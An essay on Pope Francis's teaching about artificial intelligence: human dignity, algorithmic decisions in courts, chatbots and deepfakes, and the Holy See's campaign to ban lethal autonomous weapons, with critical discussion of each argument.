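# Pope Francis on artificial intelligence, human dignity and the banning of lethal autonomous weapons

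## How Pope Francis came to speak about artificial intelligence

Pope Francis led the Catholic Church from March 2013 until his death in April 2025, and was the first pope to make artificial intelligence (AI) a regular subject of his teaching. He argued that decisions about human lives must stay with human beings, that states should ban weapons that choose whom to kill, and that governments should adopt a binding treaty on AI. He made this case to presidents and technology executives as well as to Catholics, and based it on a religious view of the person that many of his listeners did not share.

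Francis, born Jorge Mario Bergoglio, was an Argentine and the first pope from Latin America. He was also the first from the Jesuits, a Catholic order best known for its schools and missions. He had been archbishop of Buenos Aires, and as pope he returned constantly to the poor, the environment and peace. Those concerns led him to AI. He worried early on about who would profit from automation and who would lose work to it, and he made sense of the technology through an idea from his writing on ecology.

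### The Holy See and the weight of its documents

Unlike most moral teachers, Francis had a diplomatic service. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church and is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory in Rome where it is based. The Holy See exchanges ambassadors with states, signs treaties and speaks at the United Nations in the pope's name. When a pope takes a position on a class of weapons, his diplomats can argue for it in talks on those weapons.

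A statement's authority within the Church depends partly on its form. An encyclical, a formal letter to the whole Church and often to everyone else too, is the weightiest kind of teaching document that popes ordinarily write. An apostolic exhortation ranks a little lower. The message for the World Day of Peace is an appeal on a chosen theme, which popes have issued for every 1 January since 1968. A speech usually carries less authority than these because it is addressed to a particular audience. A doctrinal note comes from a Vatican department (a "dicastery") with the pope's approval, so it has official standing even though he didn't write it himself.

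The ranking is loose, because theologians also look at how often a pope repeats a point and how firmly he puts it. Francis did not claim infallibility, the power to teach without error, for anything he said about AI. Still, a successor can quietly drop a remark from a speech much more easily than the argument of an encyclical. Francis never wrote an encyclical on AI. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first to it, *Magnifica humanitas* (2026). *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) compared this step with what Francis had done for climate change a decade before.

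### The technocratic paradigm

Francis's thinking about AI starts in his climate encyclical, *Laudato si’* (2015), although he barely mentions computers in it. He argued that the human cause of environmental damage was a habit of mind he called the technocratic paradigm, in which people treat every problem as technical and judge everything by efficiency.

He begins by giving thanks for technology, which he writes has cured a great many ills, and he finds beauty in aircraft and skyscrapers. But he worries that nuclear energy, information technology and genetics have given dominance over everyone else to the people with the knowledge, and above all the money, to use them, while conscience and responsibility have not grown to match. Many people, he writes, nonetheless assume that any increase in power is progress.

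Francis traces this to a changed attitude to things. People have always altered nature, but he says that for a long time they worked with what it offered, whereas modern people treat the world as raw material to master and use up. He accepts scientific method in its place but objects when people make it the pattern for the whole of life. Businesses then adopt any profitable invention without asking whom it harms, specialists lose sight of how their problems connect, and people apply a separate technical fix to each kind of damage without addressing the common cause.

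Francis concludes that technology is not neutral, contrary to the everyday view that a tool is good or bad only according to its use. He argues that technical products "create a framework" for people's lives, that powerful groups shape this framework to suit their interests, and that choices which look purely practical are really choices about what sort of society to have. To use an example that is not his, people in a town laid out for cars have to live with the distances between places even if they never buy a car.

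Francis's claim that designers build their own purposes into what they make is hard to deny. The car example supports his further claim that a widespread technology changes what everybody can do, including people who never chose it. His claim that people can hardly use modern technology without its internal logic coming to dominate them is far harder to defend. He does not seem to hold to it consistently either, since four paragraphs later he insists that people are free to limit and direct technology, citing small producers' cooperatives that have adopted cleaner methods.

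When Francis applied the idea to AI, he mostly relied on the more modest claims. In his peace message for 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), he wrote that the direction of research reflects the values of its time and the decisions of the people who design and produce its results. In his speech to the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies, which the Vatican published as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he told the leaders that "no innovation is neutral", because every technology arranges power, letting some people do certain things and stopping others. Earlier in the speech, he called AI above all a tool that can help or harm depending on its use. The two statements are compatible because the effects of AI depend on how people use it, but others have already decided much about which uses are available to them.

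*Laudate Deum* (2023), an apostolic exhortation on the climate crisis, came between the encyclical and these texts. In it, Francis wrote that the previous eight years had confirmed his diagnosis, and he named AI as part of the paradigm's new advance. He said that AI and other recent innovations start from the notion of a human being without limits, whose abilities technology can expand for ever. This is one of his weaker statements on the subject. It may describe the ambitions of some people in the industry, but he gives no example, and an engineer who trains a model to forecast storms need not believe this. Two paragraphs later, he repeats a better question from *Laudato si’*, asking in whose hands all this power lies.

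### Speeches, prayers and executives, 2019 to 2023

Francis had been putting versions of that question to technology companies for some years. In February 2019 he met Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, to discuss the ethical use of AI and the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican research body on the ethics of human life, announced a joint prize with Microsoft for a doctoral dissertation on AI in the service of human life. Dobush (2019) reported in *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope* that the prize was €6,000 and a trip to the company's headquarters.

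That September two Vatican departments held a seminar on the common good in the digital age. The Catholic magazine *America* listed Silicon Valley chief executives, a Facebook lawyer, specialists in cyberwarfare and moral theologians among the participants. Francis's speech, the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar* (2019), is even-handed about the technology. He said that robots could take over dangerous and exhausting jobs, or they could serve only to raise profits and put thousands out of work. AI could widen access to reliable information or poison public debate with false data. He was already warning that the technocratic paradigm would prevail if ethics did not keep up.

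Francis spoke more sharply in November 2019, at a conference on protecting children online that brought together Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook with police and child protection groups. In *Pope tells tech companies they are responsible for child safety*, Pullella (2019) reported that Francis said executives and investors must be held accountable if they put profit before children's safety. By February 2020, according to National Catholic Reporter (2020), he was using the word "algor-ethics" for the ethical development of algorithms.

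In November 2020 Francis made AI his monthly prayer intention, the theme on which a pope asks Catholics everywhere to pray. *Pope’s November prayer intention* (2020), published by Vatican News, reports that he asked them to pray that progress in robotics and AI might always serve humankind. The text also says, in effect, that technological progress which increases inequality is not true progress. Francis had said almost the same to the seminar in 2019 and repeated it in the peace message, so it may be his most settled view on the subject.

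The most substantial of these early statements is his speech of 27 March 2023 to the Minerva Dialogues, an annual meeting in Rome of scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers with Church officials and theologians. In *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023), Francis said that new technologies are ethically sound to the extent that they help people respect human dignity, which in Catholic teaching is the worth each person has through being created in the image of God, regardless of ability. He argued that data cannot measure a person's fundamental value, so institutions should be cautious about letting algorithms judge people on their past behaviour, because such judgments leave out the hope that people may change. He ended with a story about the Tower of Babel, in which people lamented whenever a brick fell but said nothing when a worker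 fell.

Some of the technical understanding behind these texts came from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had been a year short of an engineering degree when he joined his order and later took a doctorate in moral theology. He taught at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome from 2008 to 2025, according to the Berkley Center's profile *Paolo Benanti*, and was a consultant to the Academy for Life. He told the Associated Press that he helped to clarify the more technical terms for the pope (*The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar*, 2024). AP adds that this knowledge was useful for a meeting between Francis and Smith in 2023. Microsoft had also sought Benanti's views, so he had good access to both sides, but explaining the technology to Francis does not mean that he devised the pope's positions.

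Francis continued to meet technology executives in 2023. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), given that January, he greeted Brad Smith of Microsoft and Darío Gil of IBM as first signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles. The principles were voluntary, and one could suspect that firms were gaining papal approval while committing to little. Francis praised people in the industry who were trying to act well, and told the Minerva participants that he found their efforts reassuring. But in the same speech he asked whether national and international institutions were able to hold technology companies to account, and in December he wrote that it was not enough to presume designers' good intentions.

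### The peace message, the G7 address and *Antiqua et nova*

That December text was the message for the 57th World Day of Peace, 1 January 2024. Francis signed it on 8 December 2023 and the Vatican published it on 14 December. He addressed it to Catholics, heads of state and government, leaders of other religions and civil society, and "all the men and women of our time". It has eight short parts. Francis starts with science as a path to peace, then weighs the promise and risk of AI and turns to machines that learn. The fourth part deals with the technocratic paradigm and the "sense of limit", the acceptance that human beings are mortal and cannot control everything. The next three cover ethical problems such as automated decisions on mortgages and asylum, then weapons, then education. In the last part, on international law, he calls for the treaty. Fourteen of the sixteen notes refer to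 his own earlier texts, so he was largely bringing together things he had already said, for a much bigger audience.

On 14 June 2024 Francis spoke at the G7 summit at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy, at the invitation of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. No pope had attended a G7 before, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address a G7 summit* (2024). Leaders of invited countries, including India, Brazil and Argentina, joined the G7 leaders for the session, which was on AI. Francis also had ten private meetings scheduled that day, including with Joe Biden, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Narendra Modi.

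According to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), Francis read out only part of his five-page text because speakers had a time limit, and the full version went into the official record. The leaders in the room may therefore not have heard every sentence that later writers quote from the speech. The full text has four parts. In the first, which contains the passage on weapons, Francis describes AI as a tool both exciting and fearsome. In a note he credits Paul VI with having seen the same ambivalence in a 1964 speech to the staff of a centre for automated language analysis. Francis then explains how AI works and where it misleads, argues for a shared ethics built around human dignity, and finishes by appealing to politicians, who he thinks are responsible for creating the conditions for AI to be used well.

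The third text, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), Latin for "ancient and new", is a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. It is the longest of the three and the only one that Francis did not issue in his own name. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote it, and Francis approved it on 14 January. They published it on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian they draw heavily on for their account of the mind.

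The note has 117 paragraphs in six parts. After an introduction, the departments describe AI, set out what Christian philosophy means by intelligence, and explain how ethics should guide the technology. About half the document then covers ten fields, from work and healthcare to deepfakes, surveillance and war, before closing reflections on wisdom. The departments wrote primarily for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, although they hope for other readers too. That is an unexpected readership for a text with a section on autonomous weapons, and it explains why so much of the note is patient explanation.

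The social ethicist Alexander Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican bodies had said over several years. Unlike most doctrinal notes, according to *AI and the Vatican*, another essay on the document, it was not written to clear up doctrinal errors or to review practices contrary to the faith. Much of it comes from the earlier speeches, including the Minerva test of human dignity and the sentence about inequality and true progress. In paragraph 100 the departments quote what Francis had told the G7 seven months earlier, that no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being. Including the statement in a doctrinal note approved by the pope would make it harder for a successor to pass over.

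## Human dignity and the difference between choosing and deciding

Francis's statement that no machine should choose to take a life is the extreme case of a wider argument about who may decide what happens to people. He never set the argument out in full in one place, but its steps are easy to assemble from the G7 address, the peace message and *Antiqua et nova*:

1. A person's worth does not depend on what he or she can do.
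2. Deciding what should happen to a person takes practical wisdom, a conscience and the ability to answer for the result.
3. A machine can only choose between options, by set criteria or by statistical inference.
4. Decisions about people's lives must therefore stay with people.

In paragraph 34 of the note, the Vatican departments apply the first step to people who cannot use their abilities, such as an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering, and say that their dignity remains intact. They include this in a document on AI because they fear that people who equate human and artificial intelligence, and measure both by output, may start to value each other by output too.

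An Anglican writer who publishes as cadoyle objects to grounding humanity in intelligence because the next step is to rank people by it, and people have already used that reasoning against the disabled, foreigners and the old. The departments are vulnerable to this objection because they quote Augustine's view that human beings bear God's image through their reason. They in effect answer it in paragraph 15, where they say that the capacity to understand belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". On this view, someone in a coma has the dignity of a rational being because of the kind of being she is. But without the belief that God wanted each member of a kind to exist, it is hard to explain why the kind's usual abilities should give worth to a member who lacks them.

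In his G7 address, *An exciting and fearsome tool*, Francis (2024) distinguished choosing from deciding. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, while human beings also choose but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". He connected decision with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what is right in a particular case when no rule settles it. A navigation app can choose the fastest route to a hospital, but a person has to decide whether to leave a frightened child at home and make the journey. Francis added that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes.

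The departments also discuss conscience and responsibility, and write that only a human being is a moral agent who acts freely and accepts the consequences. Engineers often cannot reconstruct how a neural network reached its result, so it is hard to say who is to blame for a bad one. The departments therefore want a person to be accountable at each stage. People who follow a machine's advice remain responsible for the power they delegate to it.

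In ordinary English "choose" and "decide" mean nearly the same thing, so Francis's distinction proves nothing by itself. Also, even if only people can decide in his sense, they might prefer to hand some decisions to a machine that gets better results. Francis answered that people would lose something by doing so, however good the results. He told the G7 that humanity would have no hope if people lost the ability to make decisions about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines. He was defending the dignity of both the people who make decisions and the people affected by them.

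### Embodied, relational and open to truth

The departments take much of their account of intelligence from Thomas Aquinas and use it to argue that a machine cannot have practical wisdom. Aquinas distinguished reason, which works step by step towards a judgement, from intellect, which directly grasps the truths that reasoning starts from. He regarded them as two ways the same intelligence works.

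The Vatican builds on this by describing human intelligence as embodied, since in Catholic teaching body and soul form a single nature and a person normally comes to know things through the body. Human intelligence is also relational, because people learn with and from each other, and it seeks truth beyond what is useful, a search that for believers leads finally to God. The departments give the examples of an artisan who sees a form that others miss in a piece of material, and a friend who knows the right word to say. They also quote *Dilexit nos* (2024), Francis's encyclical on the heart of Jesus, in which he wrote that in an age of AI people need poetry and love to save their humanity.

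A machine learns from recorded data, including records of human experience, while a person also learns from being ill, making up after a quarrel or watching a sunset. The departments therefore conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be seen as an artificial form of it. A year earlier, in his World Communications Day message, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, Francis (2024) had called "machine learning" the more correct term and warned that the word "intelligence" can mislead. *AI and the Vatican* compares AI to a high-speed train. The train outruns anybody, but someone still has to decide which cities it should connect.

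The word "product" supports the argument less than it seems to, since a pupil's mind is partly the product of her teachers and she can still think. The argument depends on the differences in body, relationships and openness to truth, and the departments make two sorts of claim about these without always separating them. Some are about what AI is. The departments say in a footnote that even if a future general AI appeared truly intelligent, it would remain "functional in nature", and in paragraph 61 that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. No test result could refute either statement. But their claim in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" is about present ability, and a later system might prove it out of date.

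### The judge and the prisoner

Francis's main example at the G7 was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts how likely the prisoner is to commit the same crime again, using set categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessment. Francis said this can give it access to private information, including ethnic origin, education and credit rating.

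Prejudice can enter software without anybody intending it. If the police in one city stop members of a minority more often than other people, more of that minority will have a record, and the software will associate them with crime. This may happen even if the programmers delete ethnicity from the data, perhaps because the software uses credit ratings instead. In the peace message Francis wrote that algorithms risk replicating the injustices of the places they come from, and that such errors multiply easily. Every court that buys the same software will repeat its mistakes, so it can harm more people than one prejudiced judge can.

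Formally the judge still decides, but Francis warned that courts may in practice let the machine make the final decision. Elsewhere in the speech he suggested that this is because people tend to treat the result of a calculation as certain. The judge also has a reason to follow the software. If she releases a man with a high score and he reoffends, she will have to explain why she ignored it. If she keeps him in prison, nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended. After a few years, she may be signing decisions that the software has in effect made.

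In his last objection, Francis returned to his point to the Minerva Dialogues that people may change, and said that a machine cannot take this into account. Taken literally, that is wrong, because programmers can include signs of change, such as a completed course or five years without violence, and the score will change. The objection is stronger when applied to the decision that follows the score. Say that 20 out of 100 prisoners with the same record will reoffend. The software may be right to give each of them a 20 per cent risk, but someone still has to decide whether that risk justifies keeping a particular man in prison. In the peace message Francis wanted to protect compassion, mercy and forgiveness in such cases, and a judge who accepts the figure can still show mercy by giving the man a chance.

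Francis does not compare the software with real judges, who can also be prejudiced, tired and inconsistent. A prisoner might sensibly prefer a well-tested program to a bad judge. Francis's position allows courts to use such a program, since the departments accept that AI can assist human decisions if it is trustworthy and transparent, but courts may not leave the decision to it, even if it is more accurate on average. People who care mainly about outcomes will find that hard to accept.

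### Work, companionship and faked images

The claim that people's worth does not depend on their output also applies to work. In the peace message Francis warned that AI in industry could benefit a few while impoverishing many. The Vatican departments add that AI often forces workers to keep pace with machines, and can reduce their skills, put them under constant surveillance and limit them to repetitive tasks. They want AI to assist human judgement, and say the goal should not be to replace more and more human work.

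There is some tension here, because if a person's worth does not depend on work, losing a job does not reduce it. The departments answer that people also grow, form relationships and contribute to a common life through work, so income from elsewhere would not fully replace a job. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Leo's similar position, and his criticism largely applies to Francis too. He says the pope fails to weigh the harm of automation against two centuries of growth and prosperity, and never properly asks whether society should still be organised around wages once technology could free people from them.

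Francis told the G7 that chatbots would form close relationships with people, often pleasant and reassuring ones, and that it was a serious mistake to forget that AI is not human. The departments say that nobody should ever misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so for fraud is a grave wrong. They object to such relationships even when the user knows she is talking to an AI, because they think AI can only simulate a relationship. They say empathy involves understanding what another person is living through, including that person's silences, and that the body is central to it. They worry particularly about children, who may come to treat their teachers like chatbots, as dispensers of information.

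Mark Graves, a computer scientist with a theology degree, asks in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence* who can call another person's meaningful relationship inauthentic if she entered it knowingly. Thomas Banchoff, who largely defends the note in Commonweal, thinks the statement about empathy seems true now but may not stay true. The departments' safer argument is that someone who spends every evening with a chatbot is not spending that time with people who might need her, or who might visit when she is ill. They accept that AI can do good if it helps people connect with each other. Leo XIV has continued this theme, and USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* quotes his January 2026 warning against relying on AI as an omniscient "friend".

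Deepfakes, realistic but false images or recordings made with AI, affected Francis personally. In March 2023 an AI-generated picture of him in a long white puffer jacket spread around the world, and many people took it for a photograph. In the communications message the following January, Francis described deepfakes and added in brackets, "I too have been an object of this". He did not say which image he meant.

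The fake image of Francis in a puffer jacket was harmless enough, but he also mentioned audio that uses a person's voice to say things they never said. *Antiqua et Nova* says that a fake can do real damage to someone's dignity even though the image is artificial. It also warns that people who see enough fakes may stop trusting anything. This part of the argument doesn't depend on what machines are, because it concerns a wrong that one person does to another.

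### Can a secular reader accept the conclusion?

Readers who do not believe in God can accept much of this. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) starts from the equal dignity of all human beings and gives no religious reason for it. The departments hope that human rights can serve as common ground, and *AI and the Vatican* notes that several of their principles closely resemble UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

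One can argue from equal dignity to the need for human decision-makers on grounds of fairness. A prisoner whose freedom is at stake can reasonably demand an explanation he understands and a person who will answer for mistakes. A program that nobody can explain provides neither. This argument would justify much of what Francis wanted, but it proves less than his own. It leaves open whether an unborn child has the same dignity as an adult, which the departments affirm and many supporters of human rights deny.

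It also doesn't easily justify absolute bans. In paragraph 74 the departments say that doctors should never delegate decisions about treatment to AI. Suppose a program made better decisions than the best doctors, and a patient who understood this asked for it. Many defenders of human rights would say that the choice was hers. Francis could reply that a person has still made the decision that matters, but then the ban would be less absolute than it sounds.

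### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. On their view, a machine understands if something in it plays the same part that understanding plays in a person, even if it uses chips instead of neurons. The departments reject this as reducing the mind to functions that science could entirely quantify. Their example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The example oversimplifies functionalism a little, since many functionalists also care about what happens inside the machine and would not accept passing the test as enough.

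Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, answer yes in their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They cite a March 2025 Turing test in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also complain of hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". The complaint is fair against anyone who keeps naming things that AI cannot yet do. It does not apply to the departments' footnote about a future general AI, because the departments predict no failure there, but this also means that nothing a machine does could ever count as evidence for or against the departments' position.

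Leo XIV's description of machine learning as a form of statistical adaptation is close to Francis's remark to the G7 that AI works by a chain of algebraic operations. Häggström replies to Leo that a whole can be intelligent even if its parts are simple, since a brain consists of atoms bumping into each other. He grants that a pope can answer this objection by saying that people have immortal souls as well as brains, a view he calls coherent but mistaken.

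Banchoff argues in Commonweal that it is also an article of faith that intelligence comes solely from the physical workings of the brain, or that enough computation might produce consciousness. National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After 'Antiqua et Nova'* (2026) defends the note while granting that AI now finds its own ways of solving problems, but argues that AI does not grasp what things mean. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* rejects the *Nature* argument on secular grounds, arguing that it mistakes fluent language for evidence of thought.

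Filipović, writing from within Catholic ethics, admires the note but thinks the departments overlook that people have only ever approached truth with the help of tools. If relationships shape human intelligence, then relationships with machines shape it too. After ten years of working with risk scores, the judge may well think in risk scores, and keeping a human judge would then protect less than Francis hoped. Graves, of AI and Faith, goes further. He says that AI has a kind of body in its hardware and in robots, that it already acts autonomously, and that churches should offer it moral guidance as well as tell people that it is a tool.

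Even if the functionalists are right and some future system understands moral questions as well as a good judge does, it would not follow that the system may send people to prison. A brilliant visitor from abroad may not do that either. Judges get their authority from the law, and other people can overturn their rulings or remove them from office. A country might one day give a machine that authority, but it would need better reasons than the machine's intelligence and would have to decide who is accountable for its mistakes.

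### Whether AI can produce anything new

Francis told the G7 that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" but repeats those it finds, giving them an appealing form. He was describing the programs students use for their essays, which he said search big data for information and put it together. That was a poor description even in 2024. A language model mostly generates text from patterns learned in training, without looking passages up, and it can produce sentences nobody has written before.

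Seven months later, the Vatican departments wrote in paragraph 8 that AI systems can "even suggest novel solutions" that their programmers did not anticipate, and they cited this speech in the footnote. When they quoted his warning about AI's effect on education, they left out the claim that AI produces nothing new.

Chen and colleagues report that language models have worked with leading mathematicians to prove theorems, and have generated scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Such a hypothesis is a new analysis in any ordinary sense of the words, so Francis's claim is false. These results also make it hard to reconcile the two texts by saying that a machine may find new solutions to a problem that people set but cannot have new ideas.

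Most of Pope Francis's argument does not depend on limits to what machines can do. A prisoner's worth is the same whether or not a computer can prove theorems, and a system that proves them can still pick up prejudice from arrest records. Someone still has to answer for what happens to the prisoner. Even his point about education holds, because a student who hands in a machine's essay has practised nothing, however original the essay is.

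Francis's defenders can no longer argue that people should stay in charge because machines only repeat what they find. The better the machines get, the more harm it may do to overrule them, and the more tempted a judge will be to just sign what they recommend. His defenders will sometimes have to say that people should accept a worse result to keep the decision with a human. Francis never put it so bluntly, but he told the G7 that decisions, even dramatic and urgent ones, must always be left to people.

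Some later Church texts rely less on claims about what machines cannot do. According to Catholic Outlook's *Almost a Blasphemy*, the International Theological Commission concentrates on how new technologies affect the common good and relations between people, and does not dwell on whether a computer's behaviour is truly equivalent to a human's. In a passage of his encyclical that Häggström quotes with approval, Leo XIV warns that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated.

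## The argument for banning lethal autonomous weapons

Francis's firmest demand about AI concerned autonomous weapons. In December 2023 he asked for human oversight of them, and by June 2024 he was asking states to ban their use. A killing is irreversible, whereas a court can free a prisoner whom software has wrongly kept in jail.

Lethal autonomous weapons can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. Diplomats discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon and whose members decide by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the treaty's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) gives a similar description, of weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A fairly simple machine can fit that description, even one without learning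 software.

### From oversight to a ban

In the sixth part of his peace message, Francis called research on these weapons a cause for grave ethical concern and asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems. He did not ask for a ban, and the treaty he proposed later in the message was meant to regulate AI in general.

At the G7 six months later, Francis said it was urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He said this should start with greater human control, and that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

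That sentence is absolute, but the request before it is more cautious. Francis wanted states to ban the use of these weapons but only to reconsider developing them, and "ultimately" means the ban would come at the end of a process. The Vatican's summary of the speech in *Antiqua et nova* leaves out "ultimately" and says that he urgently called for a prohibition on use.

The G7 leaders did not take up the ban. In their communiqué they recognised the need for a framework for the responsible development and use of military AI, and they encouraged more countries to endorse a voluntary political declaration on the subject, which the United States had launched in 2023. A country that endorses the declaration can continue to build autonomous weapons.

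### Ten years of diplomacy in Geneva

Francis's diplomats raised the issue long before he did so himself. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi spoke for the Holy See at the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. In the text Vatican Radio published as *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), he asked states to take precautions before machines began to engage human targets. He also said that these weapons, like drones, had a "huge deficit" that obeying the laws of war could not correct by itself.

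In August 2021 the Holy See's mission warned about swarms of small "kamikaze" drones. According to Catholic Review, the diplomats feared the drones would pick the wrong targets in cities because the drones had learned from too few examples. By December the mission wanted a legally binding instrument, and *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reported its disappointment at how little the experts had achieved.

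Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero urged the experts to prioritize prohibiting and regulating these weapons. He did so three months before the pope's G7 speech, so the speech changed what the pope himself would say more than it changed Vatican policy.

In Geneva in August 2024, the Holy See's diplomats quoted the speech and went beyond it. In a statement reposted on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2024), they called for a binding instrument as a matter of the utmost urgency and an immediate moratorium on development and use in the meantime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

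### Who answers for the killing

Francis wrote in the peace message that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects". A court can try a soldier who shoots a surrendering enemy, but if a machine does it, the commander may not have foreseen it and the programmer may have built exactly what the army ordered. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could then be fairly blamed, and that fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for such deaths.

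The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman disagreed in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They pointed out that states also answer for what their forces do, and argued that insisting on individual criminal guilt could block machines that would save civilian lives. One can add that a rifle is not morally responsible either, and that a court could try a commander for recklessness if he releases a weapon whose behavior he cannot predict.

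This objection is strong. Francis's premise is true, but it shows only that a machine cannot take over a person's responsibility. States could address the problem by requiring a named officer to answer for every use of such a weapon. So his argument supports the oversight he asked for in 2023 better than it supports a ban.

### Distance, and the ease of going to war

Francis also argued that remote control had dulled people's sense of the damage weapons do and of their own responsibility for it. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, similarly argues that the person who authorises killing by an autonomous weapon never has to face it.

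Remote control was a doubtful example for Francis to choose. Soldiers have killed from a distance since the invention of artillery, and a drone operator may see more than a gunner does. She can watch a man for days before a strike and see the bodies afterwards, and US Air Force researchers have found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in some drone crews. Francis's point applies better to a fully autonomous weapon, because there may be nobody watching.

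In Catholic teaching, a state may fight in self-defence only as a last resort. The Vatican departments say that autonomous weapons work against this principle by making war easier to wage and could set off a destabilising arms race. Daniel Pacho, speaking for the Holy See in February 2026, likewise warned of a lower threshold for conflict, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

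But anything that protects soldiers makes war easier, including body armour. Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that states have a duty to use drones when doing so protects their own troops without making the fighting less just. The departments could reply that a government whose soldiers wear body armour still has to send people to war and explain why to their families. That reply seems right for a country thinking of attacking another, but it is much weaker for a small country under invasion, which did not choose the war and may have more drones than soldiers.

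The departments also consider the threat to humanity's survival. In paragraph 101 they say that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that the "existential risk" some AI researchers fear deserves serious attention. In paragraph 102 they say that the misuse of AI by malicious people is the more immediate and pressing concern.

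The departments don't explain why the step to mass destruction is small. A drone with enough explosive to kill one person is not a weapon of mass destruction, but a ruthless government could launch ten thousand of them without needing ten thousand soldiers, some of whom might refuse. This could happen without any machine rebelling, so the example supports the departments' order of concern.

The Holy See has since warned that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact unexpectedly and escalate a conflict beyond anyone's control. This would not require a machine to disobey commands or an owner to act maliciously. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the warning from the Holy See's November 2026 position paper.

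### Machines that fight more lawfully than soldiers

The case for an outright ban rests mainly on Francis's claim that no machine should choose to take a life, whatever the results. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposing case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that soldiers kill civilians because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot has no emotions, does not tire and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin did not think robots could do this yet, and he later supported a moratorium until they could.

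In *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, the Catholic bishops of England and Wales grant that lethal autonomous weapons may be more precise, kill fewer civilians and reduce the part that fear and vengeance play. They still put human supervision first. They quote the Holy See's view that life-and-death decisions call for compassion and insight, which it calls "neither replaceable nor programmable", even though people in battle often fail to show them.

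In the November paper, the diplomats apply this to the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See holds that both rules call for human virtues that no machine can exercise. As a prediction about performance, this may turn out to be wrong, because a machine might one day tell fighters from civilians more accurately than a tired 19-year-old soldier does.

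Mercy is a better ground for the Holy See's position. Suppose a soldier comes across an enemy washing in a river, his rifle on the bank. The laws of war allow her to shoot him, but she may decide not to. A machine that follows those laws perfectly will fire unless somebody has programmed it not to, and nobody can list every occasion for mercy in advance.

But soldiers also commit massacres. If machines killed a tenth as many civilians as soldiers do, defenders of Francis's rule would have to tell the families of those the machines would have spared why a human being had to make the decision. The Red Cross essayist would answer that requiring a human decision is a moral line, and that talk of "acceptable risk" hides what people are really deciding. That answer will persuade people who think death at the hands of an automatic process is a further wrong to the victim, but not those who mainly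 want fewer deaths.

### Whether a new law would help

Some governments think existing law is enough. The United States largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Anderson and Waxman also preferred to develop existing law gradually. Tomasi accepted in 2014 that these weapons must pass the same legal review as any other.

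Existing law has many rules about what an attack may do but few about how closely a person must direct it. Two armies can both promise to obey the laws of war while one gives an officer ten minutes to look at each target and the other lets the software fire without that review. A treaty could set a common standard for human control.

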